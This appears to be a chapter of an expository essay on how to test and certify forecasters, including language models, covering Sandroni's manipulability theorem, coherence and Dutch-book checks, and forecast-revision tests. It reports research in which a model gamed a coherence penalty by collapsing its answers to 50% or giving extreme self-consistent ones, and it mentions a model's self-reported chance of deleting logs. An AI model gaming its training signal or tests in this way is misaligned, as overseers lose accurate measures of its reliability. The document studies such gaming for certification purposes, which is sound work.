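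A tester can make the calibration test stricter by checking selected days separately. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives the example of weather that repeats two dry days and then two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But rain always follows two dry days, so checking the forecasts made after two dry days would catch this forecaster, though not one who had prepared for that check. In the long run, some randomized strategy will even pass every check that a computer could carry out.

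### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem goes well beyond calibration. His theorem applies to a tester who watches a single forecaster for a limited time and then returns a pass or a fail. It has three further assumptions:

- The tester places no restriction on the process that produces the outcomes.
- Whatever the process is, a forecaster who announces its true probabilities passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for example 95%.
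- The forecaster knows the test and can randomise.

Under these assumptions, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process has a strategy that passes with practically the same probability on every possible sequence of outcomes. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, give a short version of the proof, which runs as follows:

1. An opponent chooses the process, and the forecaster chooses a theory, which is a rule giving a probability after every possible history. The forecaster wants to maximise the chance of passing.
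2. Suppose the forecaster knows how the opponent will choose. If the opponent picks one of several processes at random, the result is itself a process. For example, suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin to decide whether every day will have a 90% or a 10% chance of rain. The true probability of rain is then 50% on the first day and moves towards 90% or 10% as the days go by.
3. The forecaster announces the probabilities of this combined process. They are true, so the forecaster passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
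4. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to anything the opponent does. Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem, which allows infinitely many strategies, gives the forecaster a single random strategy that passes with a probability above 1 − ε − δ against every process. Here δ can be as small as one likes.
5. Any fixed sequence of outcomes is also a process, one in which that sequence is certain. The strategy therefore works on every sequence.

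*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes one test for which an ignorant forecaster's strategy is easy to calculate. A forecaster passes by giving the observed sequence a higher probability than a benchmark did. Suppose the test lasts ten days and the benchmark is 50% every day. Each of the 1,024 possible sequences then has a benchmark probability of 1/1,024. The ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it a probability of zero, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. Because 1/1,023 is higher than 1/1,024, the forecaster fails only if the chosen sequence occurs. Whatever the weather, the chance of passing is therefore 99.9%.

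The forecaster wins by a tiny margin, and the tester could require a larger one. Suppose a pass requires the observed sequence to be at least 20 times as likely under the forecasts as under the benchmark. If each day really has a 50% chance of rain, the expected value of this ratio is at most 1 for any forecaster, so no strategy can pass more than 5% of the time. The ignorant forecaster can no longer count on passing, which is why beating a base rate by a wide margin can be good evidence of knowledge. But an expert who correctly says 50% every day has a ratio of exactly 1 and also fails. Sandroni's theorem does not apply to this test because the test rejects experts who know nothing beyond the benchmark. Rejecting them is reasonable for a buyer who already has the benchmark.

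A fixed pass mark has a similar drawback. No forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.25 on fair coin tosses, so a tester who requires 0.20 or lower will nearly always reject even a forecaster who knows the coin is fair, if the series of tosses is long. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the logarithmic score. To set a mark that is fair to experts, the tester has to know in advance how unpredictable the process is.

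Hiding which test will be used does not help if the forecaster knows the odds of each, because a random choice among fair tests is itself a fair test. Olszewski and Sandroni note that no strategy can pass all such tests at once, so secrecy may help against a forecaster who doesn't know the odds either. Extending the test to infinitely many days is not enough to rule out ignorant forecasters. Shmaya proved in *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) that an ignorant forecaster can pass essentially any test that is fair to experts and uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way.

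### Forecasts for histories that did not happen

Shmaya's result assumes Dawid's prequential principle, under which a tester looks only at the actual forecasts and outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni drop this principle and require the forecaster to provide a complete theory before any outcomes arrive, so the tester also knows what the forecaster would have predicted after every other sequence of outcomes.

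Their test starts from a fixed list of infinite sequences, chosen so that every possible beginning continues into at least one of them. Around each listed sequence, the tester marks a region containing all the sequences that agree with it up to a certain day. The tester chooses these days late enough that the regions together, leaving out the listed sequences, have a probability of at most 1/2 under the theory. The tester then repeats the procedure with smaller regions, whose total probability is at most 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. The tester rejects the theory if the outcomes follow a sequence that is not on the list and falls inside at least one region in every round.

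A true theory fails this test with probability zero, because the probability that the outcomes stay inside the regions shrinks to zero. If an ignorant forecaster picks a theory at random, there are always some sequences on which the forecaster is certain to be rejected. The tester needs the whole theory because the regions depend on the probabilities it gives to sequences that may never occur.

The test gives only limited protection against ignorant forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. The sequences that make the forecaster fail form a topologically large set, but that set can have probability zero. They also note that for any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can find a strategy that will almost certainly pass if the real process is on the list. A version of the test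 rejects theories in finite time, but Foster and Vohra warn that catching an ignorant forecaster can take an extremely long time.

The earlier article *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a tester who wants this protection has to ask for such conditional forecasts. It considers tests that reject forecasters without using predictions conditional on data that has not yet arrived. An ignorant forecaster can pass many of these tests that are fair to experts. Tests that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing have to use those conditional predictions, which a forecaster who reports only tomorrow's probability doesn't supply.

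Human experts could hardly supply a forecast for every possible history. Daily rain forecasts over thirty days would require more than a billion, one for each sequence of wet and dry days that could precede a forecast. A language model with fixed weights might do better, although this is an inference and Olszewski and Sandroni do not discuss such models. The tester could save a copy of the model, give it invented news from a history that did not happen, and ask for a forecast. The tester could do this even after the real outcomes were known, as long as the copy had no access to them.

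This would make the test easier to apply to a model than to a person, but several problems would remain. Nobody could query a billion histories, so the tester would have to use a sample, which the theorem does not cover. The model might recognise invented news and treat it differently from real news. Its answers might also change with the wording, in which case there would be no single theory to test. Above all, the tester still has to compare the theory with real outcomes, and the ministry has none for 2040. The company is better placed because it can stage an invented situation and watch what the model does, while the ministry cannot rerun the economy.

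### Assumptions about the process

The tester can also avoid this problem by assuming something about how the outcomes arise. Suppose everyone knows that the outcomes are tosses of one of ten coins, whose chances of heads are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The forecaster has to name the coin before the first toss. After 2,000 tosses the tester can identify it almost without error, because neighbouring coins differ by 10 percentage points and the standard error of the observed share of heads is at most 1.1 points. An expert who knows the coin passes, while someone who guesses at random has about one chance in ten of passing.

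Sandroni's argument fails here at its third step. If the opponent picks a coin at random, the true probabilities are those of a mixture of the ten coins. The mixture's probability starts at 50% and changes with each toss, unlike that of any of the ten coins. Under the rules, the forecaster cannot announce the mixture, and the tester doesn't have to pass it.

Pomatto generalizes this by showing that a class of processes allows a reliable test in finite time exactly when some weighted average of its members differs sufficiently from every member. The best tests compare the forecaster with an imaginary rival who starts from such an average and updates it as outcomes arrive. A forecaster who knows the process should beat this rival, but an ignorant one cannot be sure to. Pomatto finds conditions under which the test works for several familiar classes, including Markov processes, in which the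 next outcome depends only on the present state.

Some natural assumptions, such as exchangeability, don't help in finite time. Outcomes are exchangeable if their order doesn't affect their probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable series behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias was itself drawn at random. Mixtures of exchangeable processes are also exchangeable, so the forecaster may announce them, and Sandroni's argument still holds for any finite number of outcomes. Sandroni and Shmaya prove that a test exists if the series is infinite, since one can then learn the coin's exact bias from the outcomes and the forecaster's initial beliefs about it from the forecasts.

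In this case, letting an ignorant forecaster pass may do no harm. A forecaster who starts out thinking every bias of a coin equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, will put the chance of heads on the next toss at (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 70 heads in 100 tosses, that is 69.6%. Sandroni and Shmaya show that such forecasts approach those of an expert for every exchangeable process. The forecaster has learned from the tosses, so a client who needs the next forecast loses little. But when any process is possible, no method of learning works for all of them, and an ignorant forecaster can pass even though the forecasts remain far from the truth.

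A tester who relies on assumptions like these has to defend them. The outcomes of forecasting questions about elections, wars and inventions are not repeated flips of one coin, and nobody has a short list of the processes that might produce them.

### Comparing forecasters

With two forecasters, a tester can look at the days on which they disagree. On days when one says 90% and the other says 10%, at most one of them can be calibrated. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test (2008) uses this idea. For each combination of forecasts, the tester compares the frequency of the event with what each forecaster said. An ignorant forecaster might choose forecasts so that rain falls on 70% of all the days with a 70% forecast. But if an expert said 40% on some of those days, it will rain on about 40% of them, and the ignorant forecaster will fail. According to *A Cardinal Comparison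 of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019), an expert who knows the true probabilities always passes this test, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster competing with an expert fails under all but a topologically small set of processes.

In the same year Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a simpler test, which compares two forecasters by the product of the probabilities each gave to what happened. If only one forecaster knows the truth, then either the test identifies the expert or the two forecasts were close, in which case picking the wrong forecaster does the client little harm.

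These results depend on one of the forecasters knowing the truth. In an example from Kavaler and Smorodinsky, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. If it rains on five of ten days, that record is about 135 times as likely under the 60% forecasts as under the 10% forecasts. The forecaster who said 60% would score 0.993 on their scale from 0 to 1, despite being wrong by 10 percentage points every day. The score shows that this forecaster is better than the other, but it puts no bound on the error of either.

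Foster and Vohra describe a further result by Olszewski and Sandroni: if none of the forecasters knows the truth, each can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test designed to find one who does. A forecaster who can see the others' forecasts can pass more easily by copying them, as the copied market prices on ForecastBench showed. Forecasts copied from an expert will match the expert's every day, so comparing the two forecasters will not reveal which one copied.

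### Ordinary forecasters

Sandroni's theorem and the 1998 result on calibration are worst-case theorems. They prove that an ignorant forecaster has a strategy for passing even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. They do not imply that a forecaster who passes is probably ignorant. That depends on how often ignorant forecasters use such strategies, and many clearly don't. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's study of pundits between 1985 and 2005, in which optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. Since forecasters like these fail calibration tests, a pass is some evidence of skill. It is weaker evidence if a developer trained the model to be calibrated or corrected its forecasts afterwards.

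A strategy for passing a test without knowledge of the process may also exist but take too much computation to use. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, designed by Lance Fortnow and Vohra, that treats the outcomes as a number followed by its possible factors. A forecaster fails by giving a low probability to a correct factorisation when it appears. Passing without knowledge of the process would require a fast method of factoring large numbers, which would break widely used encryption. An ignorant forecaster can still pass ordinary calibration tests, because the strategies for those take little computation.

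These theorems also define an expert as someone who knows the probabilities at the outset, whereas Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define one as someone who can find things out. They consider a contract under which the forecaster receives a fee, names the least likely outcome, and pays a penalty if it happens. Suppose there are two outcomes, the fee is 45 and the penalty is 100. A charlatan who thinks the outcomes equally likely expects to pay 50 and will refuse. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, an expert can run a pilot study that cuts the chance of the penalty to 3/8. If the study costs 5, the expert expects to pay 42.5 in total and will accept. A charlatan who is confidently mistaken will accept too, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan.

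Finally, the calibration strategies need feedback, which the ministry's questions would not provide. If all hundred questions settle in 2040, an ignorant forecaster cannot use earlier outcomes to correct later answers. No set of answers would be calibrated both if every question came out yes and if every question came out no. But an expert could fail too. Suppose all hundred answers depend on whether one recession happens, and its true probability is 30%. The expert says 30% a hundred times, then either all of the events happen or none do, and a calibration test would reject the expert either way. To use such a test fairly, the ministry would have to show that its questions are close to independent, which it cannot do from the forecasts alone.

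## What do contradictions between forecasts reveal?

Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong, as the models that answered 90% and 10% to every question showed, but when forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and the ministry can look for contradictions now. Suppose its model gives a 3% chance that AI will cause major dislocations in white-collar employment by 2040. In separate sessions, the model gives a 20% chance that AI systems will be able to do most office work by then, and a 40% chance of major dislocations if they can. Multiplying the last two answers gives an 8% chance that both things happen. Major dislocations can't be less likely than the combination of major dislocations and AI that can do most office work, so at least one of the three answers is wrong, though the ministry still doesn't know which.

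The company can check self-reports in the same way. Suppose its model estimates a 0.1% chance that it will delete logs in any single session, and a 5% chance that it will do so in at least one of ten sessions. The chance over ten sessions can be at most ten times the chance in one, or 1%, so these estimates conflict too.

Finding contradictions is cheap and needs no outcomes. It is less clear whether a model with few contradictions is likely to be accurate.

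### Turning a contradiction into a bet

Bruno de Finetti published the theorem behind these checks in 1937. For a finite set of events, each stated probability serves as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bettor may buy or sell tickets, including fractions of a ticket, at these prices. By the theorem, the prices agree with some probability distribution exactly when no combination of trades guarantees the bettor a profit. A combination that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

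To measure incoherence, one lists the possible outcomes, or worlds, in just enough detail to settle every event. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in world j and 0 otherwise. Let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on event i, with a negative number for a sale. The arbitrage profit is then

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

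The sum is the bettor's profit in world j, and the minimum is the profit in the worst world. The limit on the total stake prevents the bettor from multiplying a small gain indefinitely. The problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly as long as the list of worlds is short, but twenty logically unrelated events already produce more than a million worlds.

In one example from *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar asked a model about a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of the stock's recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave a probability of 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1.

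A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges, for 0.1333 and 0.1278, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722, which leaves the bettor 0.0111 ahead. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third on one ticket and pays out a third on the ticket sold. If it falls outside both, no ticket pays anything, so the bettor keeps the 0.0111 in every case.

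Arbitrage profit also measures how far the stated probabilities are from coherence. In the example, raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them add up, and any other correction would change at least one of them by at least that much. The minimax theorem, which is also used in the strategies for passing calibration tests, explains why this amount equals the arbitrage profit. Suppose an opponent picks a probability distribution over the worlds and the bettor then picks the stakes. The bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose stated probability differs most from the opponent's, so the opponent picks the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the bettor can guarantee the same amount when choosing first.

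True probabilities, if they exist, are coherent, so at least one of the three answers about the stock must be wrong by 1.1 percentage points or more. In general, arbitrage profit is a lower limit on the largest error in a set of forecasts, but a certificate needs an upper limit. For example, Andrews and Sarkar describe a dogmatic forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, and the arbitrage profit of these forecasts is zero.

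### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar measured the arbitrage profit of 15 language models. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. The models saw each stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. The researchers divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked about each event in a separate session, as unconnected users might.

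The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with 0.1994, nearly a hundred times as much. Rounding the answers to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in arbitrage profit, but only 32 differed significantly in Brier score. The two measures still ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

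Coherence would be an excellent proxy measure if a correlation that high held for other subjects, but it may not, because next-day returns are very hard to predict. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew the curve and nothing about the stock would have a Brier score of about 0.205 on the 14 events. The models' scores lie on both sides of this figure. A model could therefore do about as well as any other by stating sensible frequencies. Contradictory answers cannot all match those frequencies, so incoherence raises the Brier score almost directly on these questions. The link may be much weaker for questions about employment or elections, where knowledge of the subject can make a large difference.

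OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B ten days before the first date in the sample, but several of the other models have training data that extends past the last date. Andrews and Sarkar warn that this may have improved those models' accuracy scores. A model that remembered every outcome would have a perfect Brier score and an arbitrage profit of zero, so recall could also produce part of the correlation. It probably produced little, because the researchers withheld the stocks' names and no model's Brier score was far below what the bell curve alone would give.

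### Same events, different wording

Andrews and Sarkar inserted one of seven notes into the questions they gave GPT-OSS-120B. None of the notes should have affected the forecast, but most significantly increased incoherence. The largest increases, to roughly ten times the original figure, came from a note expressing optimism and one saying the user had a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. This would be explained if the model shifted its forecasts towards 70% on every question, since the probabilities of an event and its opposite would then add up to more than 100%.

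Adding useful information to the prompt did not reliably reduce incoherence either. Incoherence fell when the prompt included how often past returns had landed in each range, but rose when the prompt told the model to count those frequencies itself and start from them. It also rose when the prompt named the company and quoted a news headline about it.

The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so these contradictions were not random noise, and averaging the answers removed little of the incoherence. But when the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single session, the contradictions almost disappeared. This shows that the model can make a list of numbers add up, but not that its answers to separate users rest on one stable estimate. To test that, a certifier has to ask related questions in separate sessions.

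*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why the form of a question matters. The paper has a single author and has had no outside review, but this part of its argument is simple. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 70% of the time, and those who deny it do so 30% of the time. A model that has learned to continue such text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 70% when the question is formal and 30% when it is casual. Each figure is the correct probability that a writer using that style would assert the claim, but together they are incoherent as estimates of whether the claim is true. More training text of the same kind would not remove the conflict.

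Dragonevskiy also put the same statements to small Qwen models as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. The average gap between the two answers was about 30 percentage points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about 4 points for the one with 3 billion, and about 13 points for the one with 7 billion, so larger models were not always more consistent.

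Questions with more logical connections also showed more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added events that linked two stocks, the arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024. Part of such a rise is automatic, because a bettor with more tickets to trade can never do worse. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were logically connected. The arbitrage profit was still higher for the more closely connected sets, by 0.0010 for events about two stocks and 0.0021 for events about two days.

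The method works just as well on questions that nobody can score yet. When asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years later, the model had average arbitrage profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. All three are higher than the figure for the next day, but they don't increase between two years and ten. They therefore give no evidence that forecasts for 2035 are less accurate than forecasts for 2027.

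### Four checks, then ten

Researchers had begun testing language models for contradictions a few years earlier. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted a way to find errors in models whose answers people cannot judge. They used four checks on forecasts:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%.
- Two wordings of one question should get the same answer.
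- Forecasts of quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, should do the same over successive years.
- Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule, so that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of B times the probability of A given B.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" scored each violation of consistency between a model's forecasts from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-3.5 had strong violations on 53% of the pairs of questions about an event and its opposite, and GPT-4 had them on 11%. The improvement was much smaller on tests of Bayes' rule, where the rate of strong violations fell from 69% to 59%.

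They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board doesn't change the game if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. But in 20% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 under some rotation or reflection, and in 0.09% it changed by more than 0.5. Each large change shows that Leela seriously misjudged a particular position. Leela is still a superb player, so contradictions alone do not show that a system is worse than its rivals.

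Fluri and colleagues measured each kind of contradiction on its own scale, which made the results hard to combine. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten checks and put them all on one scale. They imagine that the forecaster runs a market and a trader can move its prices. If the trader moves the price of an event from p to p′, the trader's profit is log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. They score a contradiction by the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

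Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another. If the trader moves both prices to 55.5%, the profit is 0.095 whether or not the event happens, and no other pair of prices guarantees more. The profit is log(0.555/0.7) + log(0.555/0.4) if the event happens and log(0.445/0.3) + log(0.445/0.6) if it doesn't.

The logarithms make this measure more sensitive than the linear program to contradictions about rare events. For an event with probability p whose opposite has probability q, the guaranteed profit is

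−2 log[ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ].

If a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, someone betting against it can make a guaranteed profit of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as their threshold for failing a check. Suppose the ministry's model gives 3% to dislocations and 87% to no dislocations. Each pair's total is 10 points away from 100%, so the linear program treats the two cases alike. The logarithmic profit is nearly four times as high in the ministry's case, at 0.038. The higher figure seems right for the ministry, because 87% for no dislocations implies a 13% chance of dislocations, more than four times the 3% the model gave directly.

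### Do the checks predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used two sets of questions with known outcomes: 242 from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. The table gives the correlation between each check's arbitrage profit and the Brier score. A positive number means that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. The last column gives the result that the requirements imply for a forecaster who answers 50% to every question.

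| Check | What coherence requires | Platform questions | News questions | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same in both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
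| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
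| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Negation, the simplest check, did so only on the platform questions. On the news questions, forecasters with more negation errors tended to be slightly more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a bad forecaster can pass the paraphrase, negation and expected evidence checks by always answering 50%. By the table's requirements, this forecaster would pass seven of the ten checks. The three it would fail have the three highest correlations on the news questions, and two of them have the highest on the platform questions. This is possibly because some weak models give answers closer to 50% when they know little. They would do well on most checks but still fail the conditional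 ones, since 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

These correlations come from a small group of forecasters. With a dozen independent forecasters, the 95% interval would be about −0.12 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.49, and about 0.73 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.92. The real uncertainty is larger because forecasters built on the same model are not independent.

Coherence may also predict accuracy only because better models are better at everything. Paleka and colleagues raised this possibility and compared their checks with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Error rates on MMLU's college-level questions correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49. A second measure of incoherence, which expresses contradictions in standard deviations, reached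 0.85 and 0.66.

A certifier could look up a model's MMLU score, so the checks are useful to the extent that they separate models with similar scores. How well they do this depends on how closely incoherence follows MMLU errors. If that correlation were 0.7, the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score on the platform questions, after controlling for MMLU, would be about 0.39 for the ten checks combined and 0.90 for the conditional check. The conditional check would then add a good deal to the MMLU score, but it looks especially strong partly because it had the highest result of the ten. A fair test would choose it in advance and apply it to new models.

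### Making forecasts agree

If incoherence caused inaccuracy, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It generates questions related to the original, collects a model's answers to all of them, and works out the prices a trader would set to guarantee the largest profit. It then returns the trader's price for the original question. With GPT-4o mini, the program made forecasts more coherent on the checks it used, but it did not reliably reduce contradictions on other checks or improve accuracy.

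This is compatible with a known mathematical result, for which Dragonevskiy gives a short proof. Replacing an incoherent set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared error whatever happens. The guarantee covers the total, not each forecast, and the guaranteed reduction can be very small. In the stock example, the total for the three forecasts falls by 3 × 0.0111², or about 0.0004.

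Making the ministry's two forecasts coherent can make the one it asked for less accurate. The nearest coherent replacement for 3% and 87% is 8% and 92%. If the true chance of dislocations is 3%, the second forecast moves 5 points closer to the correct 97%, but the forecast the ministry asked for goes from correct to 5 points too high. ArbitrageForecaster has the same problem because it keeps only one forecast from each set.

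Dragonevskiy found that forcing a small model's answers about known facts to agree had mixed results. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of paraphrases. The model's answers to the paraphrases were no better than chance to begin with, so averaging them could not be expected to make them more accurate.

Instructing a model to be consistent has also had narrow effects. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the model did no better on Bayes' rule.

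### Training on outcomes and training on coherence

Training a model to forecast better can make it more coherent even when nothing in the training rewards coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 52,000 questions written from news articles. They rewarded it for correct answers and for stating probabilities that fitted the results. The trained model was more accurate and better calibrated on later events. On Paleka and colleagues' set of questions that settle by 2028, its forecasts also contained fewer contradictions than before training.

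The size of this improvement is uncertain. The main text reports a reduction of 44% in arbitrage profit and 19% on the second measure, but the detailed results in the appendix give 15% and 4%, which fit the averages listed there. The improvement also varied between checks. Arbitrage profit fell by 75% on the "and" check and by 67% on the consequence check, but it rose by 46% on negation. It fell by only 15% and 3% on the two conditional checks, which had predicted accuracy best in the earlier comparison of models. A certifier relying on those two checks would have seen little sign that this model had become a better forecaster.

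Other proposals would train on coherence directly. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests using the arbitrage profit from the linear program as a penalty during training. Developers could generate as many sets of related questions as they liked, including questions about the distant future, without waiting for outcomes or paying people to label answers. De Finetti's theorem works in both directions, so if the arbitrage profit for a set of answers is zero, no other test of coherence can find a fault in them. Andrews stresses that a coherent model's probabilities could still be terrible, and proposes adding the penalty to other training signals.

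Dragonevskiy's experiments show that training a model to be consistent can fail without those other signals. He trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on known facts while penalizing contradictions between statements and their negations and between different formats of a question. The typical incoherence on negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, the model avoided the penalty either by moving all its answers to 50% or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

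He then added a Brier penalty for statements whose truth was known. In ten new runs, typical incoherence on negation was 0.0015, and the model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for a model trained on the facts alone. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. Without the penalty for contradictions, the Brier penalty still reduced negation errors by more than half, but answers in different formats agreed no better than before. Those disagreements disappeared only when he penalized them.

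The same settings were less stable for a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs lost most of its factual accuracy. Even before this training, the larger model had seemed almost perfectly coherent within a single format. Dragonevskiy later found that it gave probabilities near 0% or 100% on nearly everything, so part of its apparent coherence was overconfidence. Certifiers can guard against this by including questions the model can't know the answers to, such as ones about invented people and places, and checking whether its probabilities become less extreme.

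Training on coherence would also change how much evidence a coherence check provides. In the earlier example, 90% of reliable forecasters and 60% of unreliable ones would pass the check, so a pass was some evidence of reliability. If developers train every model until 90% of the unreliable ones pass too, the result is no longer evidence either way. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary look for checks on which a model is likely to do badly. A certifier could do the same with checks that the developer has not seen. Training and prompting did little to improve results on checks they did not target, which suggests that this would often expose a model that had only learned to pass the familiar ones.

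## What can be learned from how a forecast changes?

The ministry can ask its model the same question every month until 2040. It will soon have a series of forecasts of one event, and it can examine how they change before the outcome is known. Coherence checks compare answers given at one moment, so a forecaster could pass them every month and still revise its answers in ways the news does not justify.

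### Why the average change should be zero

Suppose a survey next year will show whether companies have sharply cut their hiring of junior office staff. The model thinks a sharp cut has a 60% chance if major dislocations are coming by 2040, and a 10% chance if they aren't. Its present forecast of dislocations is 3%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives two possible forecasts for next year:

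- The survey shows a sharp cut with probability 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 11.5%, and the forecast rises to 0.018/0.115 = 15.7%.
- The survey shows no sharp cut with probability 88.5%, and the forecast falls to 0.012/0.885 = 1.4%.

The two later forecasts, weighted by the chances of the survey results that lead to them, average 3%, the same as the present forecast. This equality, called the martingale property, holds whatever the numbers. Multiplying the chance of a survey result by the forecast that follows it gives the chance that the result and the dislocations both happen. Here those chances are 1.8% and 1.2%, which add up to the whole 3% chance of dislocations. If the survey would raise a model's forecast on average, the present forecast should already be higher.

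A forecast can still be much more likely to move in one direction than the other. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. The forecast of a win rises slightly every day without a gaffe and drops to zero if one happens. Someone who saw only the days without a gaffe might wrongly conclude that the forecaster's revisions were predictable, so a fair test needs many questions, including some on which the rare, large revision occurs.

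The calculation also uses the model's own probabilities for the survey results. If the real chance of a sharp cut were 50%, the forecast would rise to 8.5% on average, even though the model followed Bayes' rule exactly. Predictable revisions can therefore come from mistaken beliefs about the world as well as from bad updating. This gives revision tests an advantage over coherence checks, because each month's news is a partial outcome.

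### Three tests from economics

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, used series of forecasts of the same event to test whether earlier revisions predict later ones. If a forecaster who raised a forecast last month tends to raise it again this month, last month's increase was too small. Successive revisions to efficient forecasts would be uncorrelated, but in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of macroeconomic variables, energy consumption and oil prices, they were positively correlated. Forecasters who took several months to absorb each piece of news would produce this pattern.

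The test needs a lot of data. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, covered seven events, typically with 23 monthly forecasts of each. A series of that length contains 21 pairs of successive revisions, so the correlation between successive revisions would have to exceed about 0.43 to be distinguishable from chance. The ministry would do better to follow many questions for two years than to follow only one.

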